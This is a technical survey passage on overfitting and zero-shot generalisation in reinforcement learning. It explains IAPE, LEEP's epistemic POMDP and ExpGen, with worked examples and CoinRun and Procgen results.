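Tᴵ(s′, r | h, a) = the probability, given the history h, that action a leads to s′ and r in the current instance.

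The Markov property fails here because earlier events help identify the instance, which helps predict the next state. If the history includes two enemies before the first platform, and only one training level starts that way, the agent can in principle predict the rest of the level exactly. Bertran and colleagues prove that averaging over randomly drawn sets of instances recovers the game's transition probabilities. The larger the set, the less precisely a given history identifies the instance.

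### Why memorising pays during training

Speed-runners are video-game players who memorise a level to finish it as fast as possible. An agent can learn to do the same, for example by taking a running jump off a ledge because that level has no hazard at the landing point. Training rewards this shortcut because discounting makes an early coin worth more than a late one, but the same jump may be fatal in a new level.

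Bertran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-state game. One action gives a reward of 1 with a high probability, and the others give the same reward with a lower probability. Suppose there are ten actions, and the good one gives the reward 60% of the time while the others give it 30% of the time. Always choosing the good action earns 0.6 per step on average, which is the most any policy can earn in the game itself.

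In a single instance, however, the same actions always bring the same rewards. At least one of the ten actions is rewarded at 1 − 0.4 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 98% of the steps, so an agent that memorises a rewarded action for each step can earn 0.98 per step. If it chose at random among the rewarded actions when memorising, its sequence would earn only about 0.36 per step in a fresh instance, because most of the memorised actions were rewarded by luck.

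Lemma 3 of the paper puts this in general terms. A belief is a summary of the history on which the agent bases its actions. Let b be the belief that gives the probability of each hidden state of the game, and let bᴵ be the belief that gives the probability of each training instance and each position in its tree. Write Vᴵ for the expected return on the training instances and V for the expected return in the game as a whole. Then:

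- the best Vᴵ achievable with bᴵ ≥ the best Vᴵ achievable with b;
- the best V achievable with b ≥ the V of the policy that is best on the training instances.

A belief that generalises can therefore be suboptimal on the training set, and the best policy on the training set can be suboptimal elsewhere. Neither inequality is strict, so the lemma shows that memorising can help, but not that it always does. A reviewer made this point in the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper.

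An agent's memory of earlier frames can reveal which level it is in, but removing that memory would be a poor remedy. An agent that sees one frame at a time needs it to work out hidden facts such as how fast an enemy is moving.

### A bound on the gap

Lemma 4 connects the generalisation gap to how much the policy retains about its training levels. If every expected return lies between −C/2 and C/2, then

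E |Vᴵ − V| ≤ √( (2C² / |I|) · MI(I; π) ).

Here |I| is the number of training levels, and E is the average over random draws of the training set. MI(I; π) is the mutual information between the training set and the learned policy, which measures how much one could infer about the training levels from the policy.

The information term belongs under the square root. The proof applies a theorem from Xu and Raginsky's *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017), which bounds the gap for n training examples by √(2σ² · MI / n), where σ limits how widely the losses vary. Halving the bound takes four times as many levels or a quarter of the information. If returns range over 10 points, as in CoinRun, the bound is 2 points with 500 levels and 10 nats of information (about 14 bits), and 1 point with 2,000 levels and the same information.

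As written, the lemma claims slightly more than this theorem proves. The lemma bounds the average absolute gap, in which positive and negative gaps cannot cancel, but the theorem bounds only the absolute value of the average gap. For example, a policy chosen before the levels are drawn contains no information about them, so the lemma implies a gap of exactly zero, even though the policy's average return on 500 random levels will still differ a little from its true expected return. Xu and Raginsky bound the average absolute gap in a separate theorem, which adds log 2 to the information term. The error hardly matters in practice, because the lemma also uses a value of σ twice as large as it needs, which makes up for the missing term once the information exceeds about 0.23 nats.

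Another NeurIPS reviewer questioned Lemma 2, which states that a policy's value on a random training set equals, on average, its true value. The reviewer suspected that this holds only if the policy is independent of the set. That must be right in the usual case, where the policy is trained on the set, because otherwise the average generalisation gap would always be zero.

*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between information and the generalisation gap on all 16 Procgen games. The researchers trained standard agents on 200 levels and fitted a linear classifier to predict the current level from the features shared by the policy and the value estimate. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The estimated information correlated at 0.6 with the generalisation gap across games and ways of choosing the training levels. This estimate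 measures how well the features identify the current level, which is related to the information in Xu and Raginsky's theorem but not the same quantity.

The same experiments show the danger of minimising the information alone. When Garcin and colleagues favoured levels that were hard for the classifier to identify, its accuracy fell to 19% and the gap was the smallest of any strategy they tried, but the test scores were the worst because the agents learned less during training. Favouring levels where the value estimate was poor worked better. The classifier's accuracy fell only to 35%, but the gap narrowed without the same loss of performance.

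### The instance-agnostic policy ensemble

Lemma 4 does not prescribe an algorithm, and Bertran and colleagues do not prove that theirs lowers the information term. Their instance-agnostic policy ensemble (IAPE) rests on a more direct idea: a shortcut that works in one subset of levels will probably not appeal to policies trained on the others. It works as follows:

1. Split the training levels into M subsets. The experiments used M = 10.
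2. Process every observation with one shared network. A convolutional network reads the image, and a recurrent layer of 256 units combines the result with the previous action and its own last output to give the current summary bₜ.
3. Give each subset its own policy head πₘ and value head, each a single layer on top of bₜ.
4. Average the policy heads' action probabilities to form a consensus policy, π̄.
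5. Collect all training data with the consensus policy.
6. Update each pair of heads using only the data from its own subset, and update the shared network using the data from all of them. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) discourages the network from storing details of particular levels.

In a new level, the agent acts with the consensus policy as well.

The fifth step matters because a memorised shortcut usually takes several actions in a row. Suppose one head has learned a sequence of three moves for one level and gives each move a probability of 0.9, while the other nine heads give each a probability of 0.1. The consensus probability of each move is (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.18. The head acting alone would complete the sequence 73% of the time, but the consensus policy completes it about 0.6% of the time. The head is therefore trained on few examples of its shortcut succeeding.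 A move to which most heads give a high probability, such as jumping at the edge of a visible gap, remains likely.

Collecting data this way creates a statistical problem, since each head has to estimate what its own policy would earn from episodes in which a different policy acted. The standard correction is importance weighting, which gives more weight to actions that the head would have chosen more often than the consensus policy did:

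w = Πⱼ πₘ(aⱼ | bⱼ) / π̄(aⱼ | bⱼ), limited to the range from ½ to 2.

The product runs over the steps taken so far. The algorithm multiplies each reward, and the predicted value at the end of the stretch of play, by its weight w. The result is the target for the value head. The policy head then raises the probability of actions that did better than the value head predicted.

The limits keep a few unusual episodes from dominating the estimate, but they also introduce error. Even a ratio of 1.1 at every step pushes the product past 2 after eight steps, and the method looks up to 256 steps ahead, so the correction is exact only while a head stays close to the consensus.

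### Results on CoinRun

Bertran and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels for 256 million frames and tested them on an unlimited set of levels. The coin was worth 10, so a return of 8 corresponds to reaching it in 80% of episodes. The baseline used only batch normalisation, which keeps signals inside the network within a stable range. Two other agents added L2 regularisation, and one of these also used Cutout, which blanks out random patches of the training images. The ensemble used batch normalisation and L2 but not Cutout. An agent trained on unlimited levels served as the target.

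| Method | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 | 2.27 |
| L2 | 9.56 | 7.49 | 2.07 |
| L2 and Cutout | 9.36 | 7.99 | 1.37 |
| IAPE | 9.54 | 8.23 | 1.31 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 | 0.09 |

The fairest comparison for the ensemble is with L2 alone, since both use the same regularisation. Splitting the levels and averaging the heads raised the test return by 0.74, nearly half the gap between L2 alone and the agent with unlimited levels. The ensemble beat Cutout by only 0.24, and the reported ranges overlap (8.23 ± 0.18 for the ensemble and 7.99 ± 0.20 for Cutout). The researchers did not combine the two methods, so the table doesn't show whether their gains would add up.

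As expected from Lemma 3, agents with higher training returns tend to have lower test returns. The baseline has the best training return and the worst test return, and the agent with unlimited levels has the reverse. The ensemble is an exception because it beats Cutout on both.

The baseline may also have been weak. In the original CoinRun experiments, which also used 500 levels and 256 million steps, a plain agent reached the coin in 80.3% of unseen levels, compared with about 75% for the baseline here and about 82% for the ensemble. The comparison is rough because the algorithms differ in several ways, but it suggests the ensemble's advantage over a well-tuned single policy could be smaller than the table implies.

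To look for speed-running, the researchers measured how many more frames than the baseline each agent took to reach the coin. On training levels, where episodes lasted 45 to 50 frames, the L2 agent took 1.3 more frames on average, the ensemble 2.7, Cutout 3.3 and the agent with unlimited levels 4.7. The baseline was the fastest, but speed on training levels is at best a rough sign of memorisation, because the spread between levels was about eight or nine frames and the ensemble was faster than Cutout while also generalising slightly better.

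The researchers also compared how often each agent chose each action with how often the agent trained on unlimited levels chose it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.57 for the baseline on test levels, 0.19 for L2, 0.15 for Cutout and 0.10 for the ensemble. L2 alone reduced the divergence by two thirds but raised the test return by only 0.02. Action frequencies averaged over an episode don't show when an agent jumps, so two agents can jump equally often and still differ in how often they survive.

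In a further test, the agents trained on another 500 levels for 64 million steps. The ensemble was consistently better than the L2 and Cutout agents at learning the new levels and at keeping its performance on the old ones.

### Where the gain comes from

To test whether averaging policies helps even when each one trains in the ordinary way, Bertran and colleagues built a second ensemble with the same subsets and heads, but had each head collect its own data. This ensemble did worse than IAPE on test levels, and its heads differed more from their average. In IAPE, the weights of the policy heads were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of around 0.92, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The weights in the second ensemble were not aligned in this way. The value heads varied more than the policy heads in both ensembles, which makes sense because levels can differ in value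 even when the right actions are the same.

Part of the result therefore comes from which policy collects the data, not only from averaging separate heads. Bertran and colleagues conjecture that acting by consensus makes the heads more similar. Another explanation fits the comparison equally well. The second ensemble's average policy first acts at test time, so it may reach situations that none of the heads met in training, whereas IAPE trains on the situations its consensus policy reaches.

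Neither version shows whether the subsets are necessary. A control in which all ten heads train on all 500 levels and still act by consensus would separate the effect of splitting the levels from the effect of consensus.

Later work shows that an ensemble can improve generalisation without subsets. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, first train one agent and then train several new networks to copy its actions, a process called distillation. Every copy learns from the same training contexts, and the copies differ only because they start from different random weights. The researchers prove, for problems with a particular symmetry, that the shortfall from the best possible return is at most proportional to

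κ · A + B / √N,

where N is the number of copies, κ measures how poorly the training contexts cover the full range, and A and B do not depend on N. More copies shrink only the second term.

They tested this on a simulated robot arm whose shoulder could sit anywhere on a circle around the goal. The table gives average returns in unseen positions over 20 runs.

| Training positions | Copies averaged | Test return |
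|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.11 |

Averaging helped, but a single network trained on eight positions did better than a hundred networks trained on four. In a harder test on a grid of four connected rooms, ten copies of the agent trained on a diverse set of situations scored significantly higher on unseen layouts than the original agent.

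These results suggest that most of IAPE's improvement probably comes from acting by consensus during training. The copies in Weltevrede and colleagues are complete networks whose errors can partly cancel, whereas IAPE's heads are single layers with similar weights on top of one shared network, so less of their error can cancel. However, heads with similar weights can still make different decisions in some situations.

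### What splitting the levels cannot fix

Each subset has to be representative of the game. Bertran and colleagues assume that every subset is large enough to show the possible transitions, but splitting 500 levels evenly into ten subsets leaves only 50 per head. In the original CoinRun experiments, even 100 levels were too few for a single agent to generalise well. For a fixed amount of information, Lemma 4 also gives a bound about three times as large for 50 levels as for 500. The shared network reduces this problem because it trains on all the levels, but each head trains only on its own subset. If a rare obstacle appears in only two of the ten subsets, eight heads never train on it but still contribute most of the consensus policy's probabilities.

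The shared network is also a weak point. One NeurIPS reviewer noted that the ensemble can counteract overfitting in the heads, but that the paper does not discuss overfitting in the representation beneath them. That representation also feeds the value heads. Raileanu and Fergus designed DAAC to avoid this kind of sharing because it encourages a network to tell levels apart. The 49% accuracy that Garcin and colleagues measured shows how strong this effect can be in ordinary agents that share features this way. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which policies benefit from training that favours information common to all levels, and separate policy and value networks learn to extract different information. Giving IAPE separate networks could test the reviewer's concern.

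The evidence for the IAPE algorithm comes from one game, and a NeurIPS reviewer wanted tests in other environments and against other regularisation methods. The most similar method is LEEP, from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021), which trained four linked policies on 200 Procgen levels and, in a maze game, had a smaller generalisation gap than a standard agent. This result supports the general approach but does not replicate IAPE.

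CoinRun also suits the method unusually well, because a cautious player can use the same policy in every level and loses little by not knowing which level it is in. Hidden gravity would be harder, because averaging removes behaviour that suits only some levels, even when that behaviour is correct. If every subset contained levels with weak and strong gravity, each head could learn to respond to the gravity that the recurrent network had inferred from the first few jumps. But if some subsets had only weak gravity and others only strong, the heads would learn to jump at different moments, and the consensus policy would mix the two.

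## Treating an unseen level as a hidden variable

IAPE averages its policy heads because when one head has learned a shortcut, the others probably haven't learned it. But this doesn't explain how an agent should act in a new level when none of its policies has trained on enough levels to be reliable. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained on few levels should act in a new one as if part of its state were hidden, even when the screen shows everything.

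Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find and feed the otters. It trains in a few zoos and then has to work in a new one. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo. It can also follow a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure, but it has to learn to read the map.

After enough practice, the robot reads every training map perfectly, so training favours the map over peeking. New maps are harder to read, and if the robot reads only 80% of them correctly, using the map succeeds five percentage points more often than peeking in the training zoos but fifteen points less often in new ones. More practice in the same zoos will not correct the mistake, because the map works better than peeking in every one of them.

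The zoo map contains all the information a perfect reader would need, whereas with hidden gravity a single frame lacks information that the player needs. But many ways of reading maps fit the few training examples and give different answers on new ones, and the robot cannot tell which is right. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and would shrink with more zoos. Rahme (2022) draws the same distinction in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, noting that the agent can see the context but does not know how the environment will behave in it.

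### The epistemic POMDP

Let M be a complete description of how a game works, including the transitions and rewards in levels that the agent has never played. A prior P(M) gives the probability of each description before training. The training levels supply evidence D, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior P(M | D), which favours descriptions that fit the evidence. The epistemic POMDP is an artificial game built from this posterior. Each episode runs as follows:

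1. Draw a description M from P(M | D) and keep it for the whole episode.
2. Draw a starting state from M.
3. Show the agent the current state s, but not M.
4. When the agent takes action a, use M to determine the reward and the next state, then return to step 3.

The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. In the zoo example, each M corresponds to one way of reading every possible map, not to a single zoo.

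Proposition 5.1 of the paper connects this game to generalisation. If the true environment is a draw from the prior, then for every policy π

J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D].

The left side is the policy's expected return in the artificial game. The right side is its expected return at test time, given what the agent saw in training. The two are equal because both average J_M(π) over the same posterior. The best policy for the artificial game therefore has the highest expected test return, and known results about partially observable problems apply to generalisation.

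The proposition does not supply the prior, and nobody can write down a realistic probability for every way a Procgen game might work. The result therefore defines a target but gives no practical way to compute it. If the prior is badly wrong, the policy that is best in the artificial game may do poorly in the real one.

Researchers in Bayesian reinforcement learning have long treated uncertainty about an MDP as a hidden state, mainly to help an agent explore. Their methods can accept lower reward in early episodes to learn more for later ones. Zero-shot generalisation allows only one test episode in each new context, so the agent has to act well while it is still uncertain.

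### Guessing until the answer is right

Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a small reinforcement-learning task to show how this changes the best policy. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and has to guess again with the same picture.

Suppose a new picture has three possible labels, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given the evidence, and later points count as much as earlier ones. An agent that remembers its guesses can try the labels from most to least probable without repeating any. It loses no points half the time, one point 30% of the time and two points 20% of the time, so its average loss is 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7 points.

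A memoryless agent sees the same picture at every step and cannot tell which labels it has already tried. If it chooses label y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct. Its average loss is therefore

Σ p(y) · (1/π(y) − 1), summed over the labels y.

The loss is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y). Here the best policy chooses the three labels about 42%, 32% and 26% of the time, which gives an average loss of (√0.5 + √0.3 + √0.2)² − 1 ≈ 1.90.

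| Policy | What it remembers | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Every earlier guess | 0.7 |
| Most likely label first, then uniformly random guesses | Whether it has guessed before | 1.5 |
| Random, in proportion to square roots | Nothing | 1.90 |
| Random, in proportion to the probabilities | Nothing | 2 |
| Uniformly random | Nothing | 2 |
| Most likely label every time | Nothing | Unlimited |

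Always repeating the most likely label would be the best policy if the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary classification. When the agent can guess again, this policy still loses no points if the label is correct, but it loses points without limit if the label is wrong.

Standard reinforcement learning leads to this policy of repeating one label. In a fully observed MDP, some deterministic memoryless policy is always optimal, and on the training pictures that policy names the correct label. Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on 10,000 pictures from the FashionMNIST dataset, which has ten labels, and limited each episode to 20 guesses. They filled its replay buffer in advance with the result of every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration cannot explain its behaviour. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the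 same wrong label until it had used all its guesses.

Two variants did better on new pictures and equally well on the training ones. One made the same first guess as DQN and then guessed uniformly at random, and the other used a separately trained classifier to guess by elimination. For example, if the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, repeating it loses 20 points on the other 10%, or 2 points on average. Switching to random guesses after the first mistake reduces the average loss to about 0.9.

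In general, then, the best policy for unseen contexts is history-dependent, because the agent can use what happened earlier in the episode to help infer which M is correct. The best memoryless policy is in general stochastic. This can hold even on a benchmark that satisfies Irpan and Song's principle. The guessing task satisfies it, since naming the correct label is optimal for every picture, but the agent cannot tell from limited data what that label is. Uncertainty about M would be harmless if one policy were optimal under every plausible M, which is a much stronger condition than the principle.

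### Why being right in most environments is not enough

Ghosh and colleagues show that a policy that is optimal in nearly all plausible environments can still do worse than random play. Suppose the agent can press a button or wait at each step, and waiting always gives a reward of 0. Pressing gives a reward of 1 in environment A, which has a probability of 99%, and −199 in environment B, which has a probability of 1%.

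Always pressing is optimal in A, and so in 99% of cases, but its expected reward per step is 0.99 − 0.01 × 199 = −1. Pressing at random half the time earns −0.5, and always waiting earns 0, the most any memoryless policy can achieve. How often a policy is optimal is therefore a poor guide to its expected return when rare failures cause large losses. A history-dependent policy can press once, look at the reward, and keep pressing only in A. The first press earns −1 on average, so the policy's expected return over 100 steps is −1 + 0.99 × 99 ≈ 97.

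The best memoryless action can even be suboptimal in every plausible environment. Suppose A and B are equally likely and there are now two buttons. The first earns 1 point in A and loses 2 in B, while the second loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B. Each button loses half a point on average, so a memoryless agent should wait, even though waiting is not the best action in either environment. Averaging the optimal policies for A and B would press each button half the time and never wait. This limits any ensemble that trains its members separately and merges them afterwards.

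The best memoryless policy is often random, and many algorithms already encourage randomness with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. In the guessing task, this bonus can produce the best memoryless policy, the square-root policy, but only if the rewards used in training happen to match the agent's uncertainty about the labels.

More often the bonus adds randomness in the wrong places. For example, suppose an agent follows a path that forks 50 times, with each turn leading to a different part of a building. The exit is at the far left or the far right with equal probability, and every other ending sends the agent back to the start. The agent can see where it is but not which side has the exit. It should choose at random at the first junction and then keep turning the same way, which finds the exit in two attempts on average.

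An agent that always turns left at the first junction never gets out when the exit is on the right. An agent that chooses randomly there, but also makes a wrong turn 10% of the time at every later junction, succeeds in only ½ × 0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.3% of its attempts, so it needs about 350 on average. Randomness helps only at the first junction, where the agent is uncertain which way to go. An entropy bonus that ignores this uncertainty rewards randomness at the other 49 junctions just as much.

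### LEEP: linking policies trained on resampled levels

Ghosh and colleagues turned the epistemic POMDP into an algorithm called LEEP, short for Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP. It approximates draws from the posterior with the bootstrap, a statistical method that resamples the data to show how much a conclusion depends on the particular sample. LEEP works as follows:

1. Form n sets of levels by drawing from the training levels with replacement.
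2. Give each set its own policy πᵢ, a complete network that shares no weights with the others.
3. Let each policy play levels from its own set.
4. Update each policy to increase its return and reduce its disagreement with the linked policy π_link.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then use π_link in new levels.

The linked policy takes the highest probability that any member gives to each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

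π_link(a | s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σ_b maxᵢ πᵢ(b | s).

The loss for each member is

L(πᵢ) = L_RL(πᵢ) + α · E[KL(πᵢ(· | s) ‖ π_link(· | s))],

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α sets the strength of the penalty.

A bootstrap set of 200 draws from 200 levels contains about 127 different levels, and any two sets share about 80. Each set represents one possible version of the whole game, so the differences between policies trained on different sets roughly indicate what the training levels do not determine.

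Suppose there are two actions, jump and walk, and four policies. One policy jumps with probability 0.9 and the other three with probability 0.1. The plain average jumps with probability 0.3. LEEP's rule uses the highest probability that any policy gives each action, which is 0.9 for both jump and walk, so the linked policy jumps half the time. If all four policies jump with probability 0.9, so does the linked policy. The rule therefore adds randomness only where the policies disagree, much as the branching-path example requires.

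The choice of rule also changes the penalty. In the same example, averaging would give the policy that disagrees a KL penalty of 0.79 and each of the other three 0.12. Taking the maximum gives all four a penalty of 0.37, so the three that agree have to move as much as the one that disagrees.

The maximum cannot restore an action that no policy considers. In the case of the two buttons, separately trained policies would never wait, and neither would the linked policy. Joint training is meant to solve this problem. For memoryless policies, Ghosh and colleagues prove that

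J(π) ≥ average of Jᵢ(πᵢ) − (√2 · r_max / (1 − γ)²) · average of E[√KL(πᵢ ‖ π)],

where J is the return averaged over the n sampled environments, Jᵢ is the return in environment i, and r_max is the largest possible size of a reward. A single policy does well on average if the members do well in their own environments and it can imitate all of them closely.

Maximising the right side, with a large enough penalty, therefore gives the best single memoryless policy for the sampled environments. If all members adopted this best policy, the penalty would be zero and the right side would equal the policy's return. The maximum must be at least that high, and the linked policy's return is always at least the right side.

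The proof motivates LEEP but does not guarantee its results, partly because the bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor before the last average is about 14,000 times the largest reward, while returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The guarantee is therefore empty once the average √KL exceeds 0.014, and in the example of the four policies that average is 0.61. LEEP also penalises KL instead of its square root and gives the penalty a much smaller weight. Rahme acknowledges that LEEP's one-step estimate of the penalty's gradient does not exactly solve the stated problem.

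LEEP's policy also has no memory, although the best policy for the epistemic POMDP generally needs it. In the guessing task, even a perfect version of LEEP would lose 1.90 points on average, while elimination would lose 0.7.

### Results on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, four Procgen games in which earlier work had found large generalisation gaps. The agents trained on 200 levels in easy mode. LEEP used four policies and a penalty weight of 1. The baseline was a single agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and an entropy bonus. LEEP's policies also used PPO, and both methods trained for the same total number of steps. Each LEEP policy used 4,096 steps per update instead of 16,384, so that it received as many updates as the single agent.

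The paper reports that LEEP clearly beat PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. Rahme gives the test returns after 25 million steps. The last row is for a PPO agent that also received the output of a recurrent context encoder.

| Method | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 ± 0.24 | 2.84 ± 0.46 | 3.89 ± 1.64 | 1.68 ± 0.33 |
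| LEEP | 6.53 ± 0.12 | 3.73 ± 0.45 | 4.16 ± 0.42 | 1.69 ± 0.18 |
| PPO with context encoder | 5.25 ± 0.50 | 2.83 ± 1.04 | 2.74 ± 1.10 | 1.57 ± 0.30 |

By these figures, the advantage in Dodgeball is almost zero. The gain is clearest in Maze, but the researchers also used Maze to choose the penalty weight. In Heist, the random player in Keshari's experiments scored 3.15, which is more than PPO scores here and not much less than LEEP. Comparisons between separate experiments are rough, but LEEP's gain in Heist may do little more than bring the score up to the level of random play.

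LEEP's training returns were equal to or higher than PPO's in all four games, and its generalisation gaps were smaller, so it did not generalise better simply by learning less in training. The difference was clearest in a Maze experiment with only 50 training levels. PPO's return on unseen mazes fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

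The researchers changed parts of the method in Maze and Heist. An ensemble without the disagreement penalty beat PPO but not LEEP. Replacing the maximum with the plain average also lowered test performance. They also tried Distral, a method for learning several tasks at once that pulls separate policies towards a shared one. It sped up learning on the training levels but did not generalise as well as LEEP. Encouraging policies to agree is therefore not enough on its own, though Distral differs from LEEP in more than one way.

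Rahme also varied the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty weight α | Maze | Heist | BigFish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.78 | 3.30 | 1.57 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 5.94 | 3.20 | 2.85 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 6.54 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 5.70 | 3.15 | 1.21 | 1.64 |

In Maze and Heist, the ensemble without a penalty achieves about half of LEEP's gain over PPO. In BigFish and Dodgeball, it does much worse than PPO, and adding the penalty only brings it up to about PPO's level. Penalty weights of 1 and 10 both work reasonably well, but a weight of 0.1 loses most of the benefit.

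In Maze, test returns also rose with the number of policies, from 5.11 with one policy to 5.85 with two, 6.53 with four and 6.91 with eight, given the same number of updates per policy. Larger ensembles represent the uncertainty better, but every additional policy has to collect its own experience.

Rahme used the context encoder to test whether an agent that can recognise its level would do just as well. He trained the encoder to identify the current training level from the episode so far and gave its internal summary to the policy. The encoder identified the level with more than 99% accuracy, but the agent did no better than plain PPO on unseen levels. Being able to tell the 200 training levels apart is not enough for an agent to know how to act in a level outside that set.

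This is evidence against only one use of memory. Guessing by elimination works because the agent records which hypotheses have failed, whereas this encoder learned to separate levels that the policy could already distinguish by appearance. The experiment does not show whether a history-dependent policy trained to handle its own uncertainty would beat LEEP.

### How LEEP differs from IAPE

Kirk and colleagues put LEEP and IAPE in the same category, but IAPE is designed to remove behaviour specific to particular levels, while LEEP uses disagreement between policies to decide where the agent should keep several actions possible.

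| Feature | IAPE | LEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | A separate subset for each head | Overlapping bootstrap sets |
| Networks | Shared network with separate heads | Separate networks |
| Memory within an episode | Recurrent layer | None |
| Data collection | The consensus policy plays | Each policy plays for itself |
| What keeps policies similar | Learning from consensus play | A disagreement penalty |
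| Combined policy | Average | Normalised maximum |

The methods collect data differently because they rest on different explanations of the problem. Bertran and colleagues collect data with the consensus policy so that training does not reward memorised shortcuts. In LEEP, each policy represents the best response to one plausible version of the game, so it learns from its own play and needs no importance weights. The drawback is that the linked policy first acts at test time and may reach situations that no member met in training. The version of IAPE in which each head collected its own data had the same drawback and did worse than the original, but unlike LEEP it had no penalty to keep the heads' policies similar.

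The rules for combining policies also differ in how much influence they give a single policy that disagrees with the rest. In the earlier example, where one head in ten had memorised a three-move shortcut, IAPE's average almost never completes the shortcut. LEEP's maximum would complete it 12.5% of the time if there were only two actions to choose from. The disagreeing policy may have found the way out of a maze, or it may have memorised a jump that is fatal in other levels.

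The original experiments cannot show which method is better. Neither paper tested the other's algorithm, and they share no game, since IAPE trained only on CoinRun. LEEP's agents had fewer levels and far less training than IAPE's. The games may also favour different rules. A wrong turn in a maze mostly wastes time, so extra randomness can help a stuck agent escape, whereas a badly timed jump in CoinRun can end the episode.

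## Using disagreement between policies at test time

When LEEP's policies disagree in a new level, the linked policy acts more randomly. This can free a stuck agent, but the agent explores slowly because its random steps often undo one another. An agent that steps left or right at random needs about 100 moves on average to get ten cells away from the closed end of a corridor, while one that heads for unvisited cells needs ten.

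*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained a separate policy whose only goal is to explore. Its method, ExpGen, shares LEEP's premise that an agent in an unseen level should act as if part of the state were hidden. If enough policies in an ensemble of reward-seeking policies choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it follows the exploration policy.

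### A maze with hidden walls

In Procgen's Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. Zisselman and colleagues removed the walls and the cheese from the image, so that the agent saw only its own position. Almost nothing in such an image depends on the particular maze, so an invariant filter would have nothing left to remove. The mazes can still be solved, because an agent with memory can tell it has hit a wall when its position does not change.

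A recurrent policy trained on 128 of these mazes solved 85% of them, but its success on new mazes never rose above that of the untrained, random policy. It had learned to recognise each training maze from its own movements and then follow a memorised route.

Always keeping to the right-hand wall works in every maze, because the agent eventually visits every corridor. The researchers used this rule elsewhere as a standard for good exploration. But an agent that recognises the maze reaches the cheese sooner, so training favours recognition. Invariance therefore doesn't fully solve overfitting. The agent can still identify the level when the walls are hidden, and filtering is no easier when they are visible, because the walls that identify a maze also determine the right route through it.

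The experiment also suggests a risk for adaptive policies, which need memory to infer the context. When there are few training levels, an agent may use its memory to tell those levels apart and learn nothing that helps in a new one.

### Training a policy to explore

The exploration policy tries to spread its time evenly over the states it can reach. Let dₜ(s) be the probability of being in state s at step t of an episode with T steps. The policy maximises the entropy of its average distribution over states:

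Entropy(d) = −Σₛ d(s) · log d(s), where d(s) = (1/T) · Σₜ dₜ(s).

An agent that divides its time equally among four cells has an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39. If it spends 70% of its time in one cell and 10% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. This objective rewards visiting varied places, whereas the entropy bonus in standard algorithms rewards varied actions, which an agent can produce by jittering on the spot.

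Nobody can count visits to every possible image, so ExpGen estimates the entropy from distances between frames. The reward at step t is

r(sₜ) = log ‖sₜ − s̃ₜ‖,

where s̃ₜ is the second most similar frame from earlier in the same episode. The method first shrinks each frame from 64 × 64 to 21 × 21 pixels to make the comparison cheaper. PPO then trains a recurrent policy on this reward. Reaching the cheese ends the episode and cuts off further reward, so the policy learns to avoid the cheese and cannot solve levels alone.

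Zisselman and colleagues trained exploration policies and ordinary reward-maximising policies on 200 levels and measured the generalisation gap as a share of the training score, (train − test) / train.

| Game | Gap when exploring | Gap when seeking reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The exploration policy had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because the two columns measure different rewards and a percentage gap in a sum of logarithms depends on the units of distance. In a separate search over settings, the version that ExpGen uses had a gap of 7.7% in Maze, and other versions had gaps of up to 19.7%, about half the reward-seeking policy's gap. The exploration policy also covered the whole maze in about 70% of levels, which is more direct evidence that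 it had learned a general skill.

One possible explanation is that the policy never receives the game's reward, so it cannot memorise where the rewards were in the training levels. This fits the information bounds on the generalisation gap, which are tighter for policies that retain less about their training set. But the policy still has to respond to walls, and Zisselman and colleagues do not settle whether exploration is also less sensitive to differences in how levels behave.

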